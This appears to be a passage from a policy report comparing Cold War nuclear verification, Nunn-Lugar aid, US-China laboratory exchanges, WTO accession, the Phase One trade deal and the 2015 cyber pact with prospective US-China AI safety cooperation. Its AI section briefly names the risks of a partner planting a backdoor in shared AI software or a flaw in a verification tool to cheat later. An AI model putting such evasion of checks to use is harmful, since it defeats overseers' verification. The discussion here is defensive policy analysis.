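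The evidence best supports the limited claim that the Soviet Union could accept agreements checked by satellite without opening up, but accepted the far more intrusive inspections agreed in 1987 only after it had begun to open. There is little sign that Western demands produced this opening. The Jackson-Vanik amendment and the Helsinki Final Act had both been in place for a decade when Gorbachev came to power, and emigration was then close to its lowest level since 1970. The opening was also incomplete, since Biopreparat, the secret biological weapons programme, was still running when the first American inspectors settled in at Votkinsk in 1988.

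## American help with nuclear safety in Russia and exchanges with China

In the summer of 1988, scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories were also preparing to measure each other's nuclear explosions. The measurements supported a treaty about conduct, but they also introduced people who worked in the 1990s on how Russia guarded its warheads and plutonium, which is closer to internal governance. That later programme is probably the largest effort any state has made to improve a former enemy's safety practice, and it continued under very different governments in Moscow.

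### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It took sixteen years to come into force, largely because the two governments could not agree on how to measure the size of a test. Soviet officials preferred to use seismic waves, which instruments can detect from another continent. American officials distrusted this method because the same explosion shakes some rocks more than others. The hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries shocks well, so a test there looks larger on a distant seismograph than an equal test in Nevada. The Reagan administration had accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit, and many American seismologists thought the administration had not allowed enough for this difference.

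The administration's own method, CORRTEX, required access to the site because technicians had to place an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

In 1987 specialists from the weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the resulting plan to set off one explosion in each country and let both sides measure it. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only for this purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. An American participant told the paper, "We have never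 seen Soviet yields before", and said that the rock samples his team had brought home were its first Soviet geological data.

On the day of the second test, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Moscow did not give up seismic monitoring, and the rules the two governments signed in 1990 allowed both methods. The treaty came into force that December, which *Lab-to-Lab*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits to the experiment. American seismologists also gained a Soviet explosion of known size, which they could use to correct their estimates of earlier tests.

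### What Nunn-Lugar paid for

The National Academies describe the joint experiments as the foundation for later technical cooperation between Russian and American scientists. That cooperation was soon needed. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and by the end of the year about 30,000 nuclear weapons were spread across four countries (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan). Soviet nuclear sites had relied on guards, closed cities and a police force that made it hard for a thief to find a buyer. These protections weakened along with the state, so the political opening that Sakharov had wanted also made the weapons less secure.

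In November 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviet Union or its successors to destroy, transport and safeguard weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually known as Nunn-Lugar. The law set political conditions, requiring the president to certify that each recipient was committed to arms control and respect for human rights, among other things. The United States nevertheless certified Russia during its first war in Chechnya. In 2002 officials withheld certification because of doubts about chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007.

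Some of the money paid for cutting up missiles and submarines and blowing up silos. Arms treaties already required much of this, and satellites could confirm it. The rest paid for work that satellites could not confirm, including trains that moved warheads to safer storage, better security at the storage sites and civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists. The Department of Energy's laboratories helped Russian institutes to secure and account for plutonium and enriched uranium by installing fences, sensors and radiation detectors at the gates, and by replacing paper records with inventories based on measurement. Congress gave the department about $6.4 billion for this work, in Russia and elsewhere, between 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

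*The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) reproduces a scorecard kept by the Pentagon. The scorecard's final edition includes these totals, nearly all from the former Soviet Union.

| | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
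| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

The warhead figure counts deactivated warheads, meaning those a state has taken out of service. It does not confirm that they were dismantled, because Russia never let Americans watch it take warheads apart. Part of the total comes from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up every nuclear weapon on their soil. Russia would also have retired many ageing missiles without help, though more slowly. The scorecard lists 24 completed security upgrades at warhead storage sites, but this does not measure how well the guards behaved afterwards.

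American and Russian officials bargained constantly over access to sites. An "umbrella agreement" of June 1992 protected American contractors from lawsuits and taxes and let American officials check how Russia used the aid. It did not cover access to every site, and for several years the Pentagon sent fencing for warhead stores that its staff could not visit. In February 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed at Bratislava to speed up the work at such sites, and the two countries finished most of it before the umbrella agreement expired.

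### Why Russia ended it

In 2012 Washington proposed renewing the agreement on much the same terms, which Russia had accepted twenty years earlier when it was nearly bankrupt. By 2012 Russia could pay for the work itself, and the Congressional Research Service reports that its officials seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites even if that meant losing the money. They rejected the proposal that October as "not consistent with our ideas" about cooperation, and the agreement lapsed in June 2013. A narrower arrangement preserved the work on civilian nuclear material but excluded the Russian defence ministry, so joint work on missiles and stored warheads stopped.

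Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. That December, at a meeting in Moscow, Russian officials told the Americans that the state nuclear company, Rosatom, would accept no more help with securing its sites, as Roll Call reported in *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). The US House had also voted to suspend funding for this work until Russian forces left Ukraine. The final law dropped that condition but required the Energy Department to finish its security work in Russia by 2018.

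Dismantling a submarine is permanent, but security upgrades last only if Russia keeps repairing fences and paying guards. After the agreement lapsed, the Arms Control Association warned that Russia might not be willing or able to maintain all the upgrades the United States had funded. Once the visits ended, Washington had no good way to find out. The gains from changing Russia's practice therefore depended on Russian decisions after 2014, unlike the gains from removing weapons. The upgrades were still worthwhile because the most dangerous years were the 1990s, when the Russian state was weakest.

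### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons laboratories

China's weapons scientists sought out the Americans themselves in the same years, though their country was not collapsing. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a first-hand account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982 and brought back a Chinese request for help with Permissive Action Links, the locks against unauthorised detonation. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. That reason looks weak, because the treaty bars helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

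Hecker went to China twice in 1994. He found safety and security poor or absent at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. At Mianyang, the centre of the weapons programme, scientists talked freely even about Tiananmen Square. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, their colleagues tested a new warhead design at Lop Nur, which foreign seismographs detected. From these contacts, the Los Alamos team judged that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", the property that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear blast.

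His hosts were interested in working on weapon safety. The US government was worried about espionage and Chinese dealings with Pakistan, so it confined the new laboratory exchange programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, under a committee from six agencies. Joint projects began in 1997. The high point was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting into one system.

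The exchanges ended within a year. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China's missiles. It then examined a document that a Chinese informant had given the CIA in Taiwan in 1995, with details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most modern American weapons. After the *New York Times* reported the story in March 1999, Los Alamos dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data.

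A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified design information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting their possible value for safety. Hecker has an obvious interest in defending his laboratory, but the panel supports him on this point. Nobody showed that the information had leaked through the exchange programme.

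Beijing then cut off contact with the American laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker attributes the Chinese insistence to wounded pride. The Chinese public had believed the Cox Report, and even relatives of the country's bomb designers treated them as thieves.

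The cooperation that resumed went mostly through civilian institutes. American laboratories gave another demonstration in Beijing in 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. A jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. Stanford ran a parallel series of technical meetings between 2014 and 2020, which Brandt and Hecker (2023) summarise in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*. Official work has since stopped, and in July 2026 experts held an unofficial dialogue at the training centre, according to NTI (2026), the Washington organisation that co-hosted it.

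Hecker saw the change in China's civilian sites over some forty visits. He is less consistent about the military sites, writing in one place that he is not sure how much they adopted and in another that he believes all Chinese nuclear sites benefited. A former director of the Chinese weapons laboratories told him in 2004 that only about 100 of their 20,000 employees worked on protecting material and related tasks. The United States was offering help with a small part of the laboratories' work, and after 1999 it could no longer observe that part.

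### Why states share some safety technology and withhold the rest

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and asks why Washington shared nuclear safety technology in some cases but not others. Hostility is a poor guide to these decisions, because Washington explained warhead locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, and refused them to China in 1982, when the two countries were on good terms.

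Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own from a general description, without either side opening a warhead. More complex safety technology depends on know-how that documents can't convey, so specialists have to work together, and each side may learn how the other's weapons are built. On this view, such transfers need scientific communities that already know and trust each other. Russian and American weapons scientists had begun to build such ties at the two test sites in 1988.

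The Chinese cases fit the theory only partly. By 1982 American locks had become more elaborate and sat deep inside the warhead, which would explain some reluctance to share them, but Washington could still have offered China the basic idea it had given Moscow. In 1999 the scientists on both sides wanted to continue, but domestic politics stopped them. Trust among experts may be necessary for complex transfers, but it does not protect those transfers from domestic politics. Ding's comparison also covers only a handful of cases, all with the same donor, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of American politics.

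A more basic objection to helping at all is that safety makes an arsenal more usable. A government that cannot trust its locks may store warheads away from its missiles, as China long did. Better locks could let it keep weapons ready to fire and hand them to more units. Help can also free money for weapons, since every rouble that Russia did not spend on scrapping old submarines was available for new ones. Hecker's account gives the objection some support. He thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted any particular secret, and that China later rebuilt its weapons complex on the American model.

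The reply is that an accidental or stolen bomb endangers everyone, and that refusing help seldom keeps a rival's arsenal primitive. Hecker believes that China may have received locks from Russia by 1994, and the two countries' weapons institutes have worked together since 1992. China's big expansion, to perhaps 600 warheads, came long after the American exchanges ended, so ending them did not prevent a build-up, though it is unclear what more help would have done. The objection has most force against locks and safer warhead designs, which directly affect how a state can deploy its weapons, and little against guarding plutonium, which does almost nothing to help deploy them.

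### Which AI safety methods resemble locks

Many AI safety methods improve the product, whereas a warhead lock does not make the explosion any larger. The standard example, which Bucknall and colleagues use, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model both less likely to give harmful answers and more useful. An army will give more tasks to a model it can rely on to follow instructions, so the objection about usable arsenals is stronger for AI than it was for warheads.

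Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They therefore prefer research on verification and shared protocols to shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used does not help anyone train a better model, and a common format for incident reports mostly records what both sides already know. But software tools for safety research may speed up other research, and a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.

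Even verification can reveal sensitive information, since people who check a data centre may learn about its equipment and weak points. A partner could also build a flaw into the checking tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also begins with the warhead locks, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation.

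This caution overlooks that only some safety methods need help to spread. Those that improve a product spread by themselves, because companies want them and researchers publish them, so neither withholding them from China nor offering them would achieve much. Companies have less reason to adopt methods that cost money or delay a release, which makes those methods more like the locks. The nearest equivalent to the locks is security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bucknall and colleagues propose common standards for it that would leave each side's actual defences secret. By cooperating on such standards, Washington would make Chinese models harder for both terrorists and American spies to steal.

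The comparison also depends on having a finished technology to share. The early locks worked, and an engineer could explain why. Developers still can't guarantee that a frontier model will behave as they intend, so much of what rivals could share is unfinished research, which, by Ding's argument, is probably the hardest kind to transfer at a distance. Washington never needed to check whether Moscow had fitted the locks, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their warheads. An AI company racing to release a model may care less about controlling it, and its government may not know enough to insist on such control.

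## China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the 2020 trade deal

China broke off contact with the American nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999, but that November it agreed with the United States on terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members negotiate trade rules and take disputes to panels for a ruling. The laboratory exchanges had involved a small part of the Chinese state, whereas to join the WTO, China promised to change how it published laws, reviewed officials' decisions in court and ran state companies. No other American attempt at engagement has sought so much change in a rival's internal governance.

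The Jackson-Vanik amendment, which had denied normal tariffs to the Soviet Union, also applied to China. Presidents had waived it every year since 1980, and after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 Congress fought over the waiver every year. In 1993 President Bill Clinton made renewal conditional on progress in human rights, then dropped the condition a year later after seeing little progress. In March 2000 he asked Congress to make China's normal tariffs permanent, so that American exporters could benefit when China joined the WTO.

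### Clinton's economic and political promises

Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, called the economic side of the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street". China would cut tariffs on goods from cars to farm products by half or more within five years. American companies could sell in China without moving their factories there, going through the Chinese government or handing over valuable technology. The United States would only have to keep its market as open as it already was.

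He understated the American concession. The yearly vote had left companies facing the threat of much higher tariffs, which discouraged them from moving production to China. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott later linked the end of that threat to a steep fall in American manufacturing jobs. Washington also gave up the leverage it had over Beijing every summer, although it had seldom gained much from it.

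Clinton's political argument was that competition would shrink the state-owned firms, so the government would no longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny" and would have fewer ways to control people. He expected citizens who ran their own businesses to want a say in politics, and cheaper phones and computers to spread ideas faster than censors could stop them. He compared controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. As early evidence he cited Shenyang, an industrial city where officials had allowed limited local elections after a large protest over unpaid bonuses.

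Bill Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", and a moment later that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform. These statements are consistent only if the political prediction had no deadline, so nobody could say when it had failed. By contrast, anyone could check in 2005 whether China had halved a tariff.

### What China accepted in 2001

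China joined in December 2001, on terms set out in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). It accepted a schedule of maximum tariffs, which any exporter could compare with the bill at the port. Its other commitments concerned the way the state worked. Among other things, China promised to:

- enforce only those trade laws that it had published, and normally allow time for comment on new ones;
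- maintain impartial tribunals where companies could challenge decisions by trade officials;
- stop directing how much state trading companies bought and from which country, except as WTO rules allowed;
- report its subsidies to the WTO;
- stop making import licences and investment approvals conditional on the transfer of technology.

China's promise about tribunals required them to be independent of the agencies whose decisions they reviewed, but not of the Communist Party, so China could comply without changing its political system.

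Beijing also accepted terms that other members did not face. A special rule let other members restrict surges of Chinese imports for 12 years. For 15 years, they could disregard Chinese prices when deciding whether a Chinese company was dumping, or selling goods abroad below fair value. The WTO would review China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year.

### A review that depended on China's answers

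This yearly Transitional Review Mechanism was the agreement's main verification tool. Sixteen WTO committees and councils questioned China on their own subjects, and the General Council, which all members attend, then held a broader discussion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 2003 round in *U.S.-China Trade* (2005). Only 11 of the 148 members took part, and seven of them sent written questions. China refused to answer these in writing before the meetings, and the review ended without conclusions or recommendations.

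GAO (2003) reported that members had not agreed on how to run the first review. The WTO normally decides by consensus and China was now a member, so no committee could easily adopt a finding against it.

In the review, Taiwan, a WTO member under the name Chinese Taipei, asked how much of its low-tariff quotas for farm imports China had filled. China gave percentages for ten products. Taiwan also asked who held the quotas and how officials chose them, but GAO's summary of the questions and answers shows no reply. Sixteen years later a WTO panel, ruling on an American complaint, found that China's handling of its wheat, rice and corn quotas was neither transparent nor fair. In another committee, the United States asked how China made sure that its tribunals were independent of the trade ministry, and the Chinese delegate named the laws that provided for review.

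The mechanism still had some value. An American trade official told GAO that delegates often got fuller answers in informal meetings. In 2006, more than four years after accession, China sent the WTO its first report on subsidies, which the American delegate welcomed as an important step. But China left out subsidies from provincial and local governments until 2016. The committees had no investigators, so they relied on what China chose to report and what foreign companies were willing to complain about.

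### Lower tariffs and a state-led economy

China largely kept the promises that customs officers could check. Its average tariff fell from about 15 per cent in 2001 to under 10 per cent by 2010, and its tariff on imported cars fell from as much as 100 per cent to 25 per cent. The government says it reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations to bring them into line with WTO rules. When China lost a case at the WTO, it usually changed the disputed measure.

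Changing a rule did not always open the market. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against China's treatment of foreign payment-card companies, which faced a domestic monopoly, UnionPay. American Express received a licence in 2020 and Mastercard in 2023, both through joint ventures with Chinese partners.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, has complained about China's record under presidents of both parties. In its last report under Joe Biden, USTR (2025) found that China still had a state-directed economy after 23 years in the WTO. A senior American trade official made the same complaint in October 2026, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). Another USTR report, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quotes in *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling,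 USTR Says*, attributes the "vast majority" of the harm from China to its state-led economic system, and much less to breaches of WTO rules.

If USTR is right about that, even a perfect review would have missed the main problem. It would have found some serious breaches, such as unreported subsidies, but also that China had kept many of its specific promises. The United States had wanted China to become a market economy, and the 2001 terms only partly committed it to doing so.

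Washington did not make full use of the terms it had won. Import surges show up in trade statistics within months, but the United States used the special rule on surges only once in the 12 years it was available, against Chinese tyres in 2009. President George W. Bush turned down every request to use it that reached him.

China also accuses other WTO members of breaking promises. It maintains that its accession terms required them to stop disregarding Chinese prices in dumping cases after 15 years, in 2016. The United States and the European Union read the terms differently, and China suspended its case against the EU in 2019, before the panel ruled. In 2020 another panel found that President Donald Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals because Washington had blocked the appointment of its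 judges. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China's commerce ministry called on the United States in October 2025 to abandon its "reciprocal tariffs".

The US Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February 2026, ruling that the president had exceeded his powers. That November, USTR proposed new ones under a different law, covering 14 economies and reaching up to 40 per cent for China if talks fail, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). American courts can overrule a president on trade, a degree of independence well beyond what China promised in 2001, yet the government still found another way to pursue the same policy.

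### The dispute over engagement

By 2018 officials in Washington had largely turned against the policy. That January, USTR declared that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry, which Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) calls a remarkable statement. Two months later Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under President Barack Obama, published "The China Reckoning" in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that successive governments had overrated their power to shape China, and that trade and diplomacy had brought neither political nor economic openness. They advised Washington to concentrate on its own strength and expect less, rather than try harder to change China.

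Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, replied that critics had accused supporters of engagement of breaking a promise they never made. He quotes Clinton's Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, saying in 1997 that political progress was "by no means inevitable", and George W. Bush saying in 1999 that there were "no guarantees". These supporters expected Chinese society to become more liberal, but they thought changing the government would also take outside pressure, which they seldom applied. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China for decades, recalled that US policy aimed almost entirely at China's external behaviour.

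Johnston also judges engagement by a standard Clinton set in 1997, when he named six areas in which engagement should draw China into international rules: security partnerships, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that China supported existing rules more than before in the first five. In human rights he sees no progress, and severe regression under Xi Jinping, above all in the mass internment of Uyghurs.

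Johnston is right that officials hedged, but he gives too little weight to how they sold the policy. In the March 2000 speech, which he cites only in a note, Clinton used the word "inevitably" at the climax of his political argument. Members of Congress who voted for permanent trade relations could reasonably have believed they were also voting for a freer China. Johnston's evidence on the five areas also supports the WTO bargain less than it seems to. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and stopped nuclear testing in 1996, so some of its best conduct in arms control came before accession and did not result from it.

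Some steps in Clinton's political argument came true. Private companies now employ most urban workers, and Johnston cites surveys in which educated young city-dwellers and Chinese people with more contact abroad hold more liberal and less nationalistic views. But the party kept control even as it lost its role as employer. It learned to censor the internet and used people's phones to watch them. The Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg, whose book is reviewed in The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, argues that Washington underestimated how resilient and ruthless the party would be.

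Both sides rely on counterfactuals that cannot be tested. Critics suppose that without engagement the United States would have started competing with China two decades earlier and would be safer today. Johnston replies that a China shut out of world markets might have been just as authoritarian but more militarised, and more willing to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. In a reply that appears in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?*, Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, praised Campbell and Ratner for their self-criticism and observed that Americans often believe they can remake another country, then feel frustrated when they can't.

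### Phase One

Trump turned from engagement to pressure. In 2018 USTR concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology and stole more by hacking. Washington then put tariffs of up to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and Beijing retaliated against $110 billion of American trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). In January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One agreement. China promised both purchases and legal reforms to the same partner under the same tariffs, so the deal allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of request.

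| China's promise | Evidence open to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services in 2020 and 2021 than 2017 levels implied | Trade statistics | Bought none of the extra |
| Strengthen protection of trade secrets and patents | Published laws, some court judgments | Amended the laws; USTR disputes their implementation |
| Stop pressing foreign companies to transfer technology | Complaints from companies | USTR alleges that China has not complied |

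China bought $288.8 billion of US exports against a commitment of $502.4 billion, or 57 per cent, according to a Peterson Institute for International Economics count reported in The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives a larger commitment, more than $535 billion, but its estimated shortfall of $217 billion is within about $4 billion of the institute's. The two bodies therefore agreed closely on the size of the breach despite using different baselines.

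The trade statistics showed that China had missed the target, but not whether it could have met it, and the reasons for the shortfall are less clear. The pandemic disrupted trade almost as soon as the deal took effect, and Beijing was also trying to buy food and energy from a wider range of countries. Chad Bown, who kept the Peterson Institute's tally, called the target unrealistic. In an article republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington, he noted that the tariff war had already pushed American goods exports $13.6 billion below the 2017 baseline, and that the agreement left the larger increase for the second year. China did best on farm goods, reaching 83 per cent of the target, as Mullen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

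Proof of the breach had little effect. The agreement gave the two sides 90 days to settle a dispute, after which either could take "proportionate" action, with no neutral judge. The Biden administration kept most of the tariffs but did not retaliate over the missing purchases. USTR opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline, and *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026) lists it as still under way. Moroses (2026) reported in *Bessent, Greer Warn China Over Trade Truce Commitments* that by November 2026 American officials were warning Beijing about possible shortfalls in newer promises made under the 2025 trade truce. Detection was certain, but Washington did not impose the penalty that makes it a deterrent in Coe and Vaynman's model.

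The purchase target also conflicted with the earlier demand for reform. In 2001 China promised not to tell state trading companies how much to buy or from which country. In the 2020 deal, the United States asked for totals that Chinese officials could hardly guarantee without giving such orders. Under the deal, buyers would follow commercial considerations, but this did not resolve the conflict. Demanding behaviour that is easy to count can reward the kind of governance that other demands are meant to change.

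China amended its Criminal, Copyright and Patent Laws, but USTR still criticises their implementation and called the pace of reform slow in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). USTR is an interested party, and its complaint does not prove that the new laws are ineffective, but outsiders have few ways to find out. Under Phase One, for example, a company accused of stealing a trade secret must prove that it did not once the owner has shown, say, that the accused had access to the secret and used materially the same information. Anyone could test whether judges apply this rule by reading enough judgments, but Chinese courts have published far fewer of them since 2021.

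The ban on forced technology transfer is harder still to check. It covers informal pressure, which may be only a remark an official makes during licence talks, and a company that reports the remark may lose the licence. Beijing had always denied the practice, so it could promise to stop without admitting or visibly changing anything. Similarly, a foreign government could read a Chinese AI safety law the day it was published, but it would need a record of inspections, penalties and delayed releases to learn whether laboratories had changed what they do.

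## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. Hacking was later one of the complaints behind the 2018 tariffs. The agreement is the closest precedent for an AI safety agreement between the two countries, because it dealt with conduct on computers and did not rely on inspectors.

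### The promise and what it left out

The agreement appears as one bullet point in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Each government agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". A theft therefore broke the agreement only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it in order to help business.

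The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that the two governments could still hack for official secrets, including those held by private contractors. The agreement would not have forbidden the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, which Washington had disclosed in mid-2015 and officials privately blamed on China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he had to salute the Chinese for the theft and that American agencies would have done the same.

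Washington wanted to keep this freedom because its own agencies used it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had spied on foreign companies, including the Brazilian oil firm Petrobras. American officials answered that they never passed what they learned to American businesses, but no outsider could check that either. *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* (2015), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, welcomed the deal as the first time China had accepted a difference between spying for the state and spying for industry. Days before the deal, Xi had denied that his government stole commercial secrets at all, and, as with forced technology transfer, the promise did not require him to admit otherwise.

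The two presidents described the promise slightly differently. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama mentioned commercial advantage. Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said only that the governments would not engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Taken literally, Xi's wording would also have covered weapons designs. When American officials later accused China of a breach, they quoted the narrower written text.

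The agreement also made limited demands on each state's internal governance. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked instead that Beijing sponsor no theft and help enforce the law against private hackers. In the fact sheet, both sides committed to answer requests for help with investigations, and ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the responses. A hotline would handle disputes over particular requests, much as a channel for AI incidents might. China's delegation was to include the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, which American prosecutors later connected to the hacking.

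### The threat of sanctions

China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. It was the first time the United States had charged another government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers, and by late August the press reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. About a week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that the measures would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if China did not resolve the issue.

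Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after the deal. Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, reported that he announced the agreement and warned of sanctions in the same appearance. He told reporters that the question now was whether actions would follow words. He never used the order against Chinese hackers, so if the sanctions worked, they worked as a penalty withheld in return for good behaviour. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, such a penalty could deter only cheating that Washington could detect.

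### Evidence on the victims' computers

Hackers leave traces on the networks they enter, so Americans could gather much of the evidence without access to China. Intelligence agencies collected some of it, but they seldom publish what they know, because that can reveal their methods to a rival. Most of the public evidence came from security firms that companies hire to protect their networks or clean up after a break-in.

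The firms then have to work out who was responsible. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes how FireEye, one of the largest, did this. Its analysts compared the hackers' tools, servers, software language settings and working hours, and considered who would want the information. When enough of these clues matched earlier break-ins, they attributed the cases to one group. FireEye admits that it never finds a "smoking gun" and that hackers can plant false clues, though it thinks most hackers eventually make a revealing mistake.

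A dispute over compliance began within a month. CrowdStrike reported that hackers with ties to the Chinese government had tried to break into the networks of seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the agreement was announced. Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts on the firm's timeline. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, said he had seen "no change in behavior", according to PBS's *Despite cyberagreement, Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue*.

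CrowdStrike's software had blocked the attacks, so nobody saw what the hackers would have taken. The firm inferred a commercial motive from the kind of company they targeted. *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, objected that this did not prove a breach of the agreement. The objection is sound, since a technology company may hold government data as well as trade secrets. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Xi, if he gave one, to reach every unit and contractor.

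### FireEye's count

FireEye's study, published in June 2016, covered a much longer period, from early 2013 to mid-2016. It followed 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. One victim was a Chinese conglomerate.

The number of networks with an active intruder fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. After the agreement, 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

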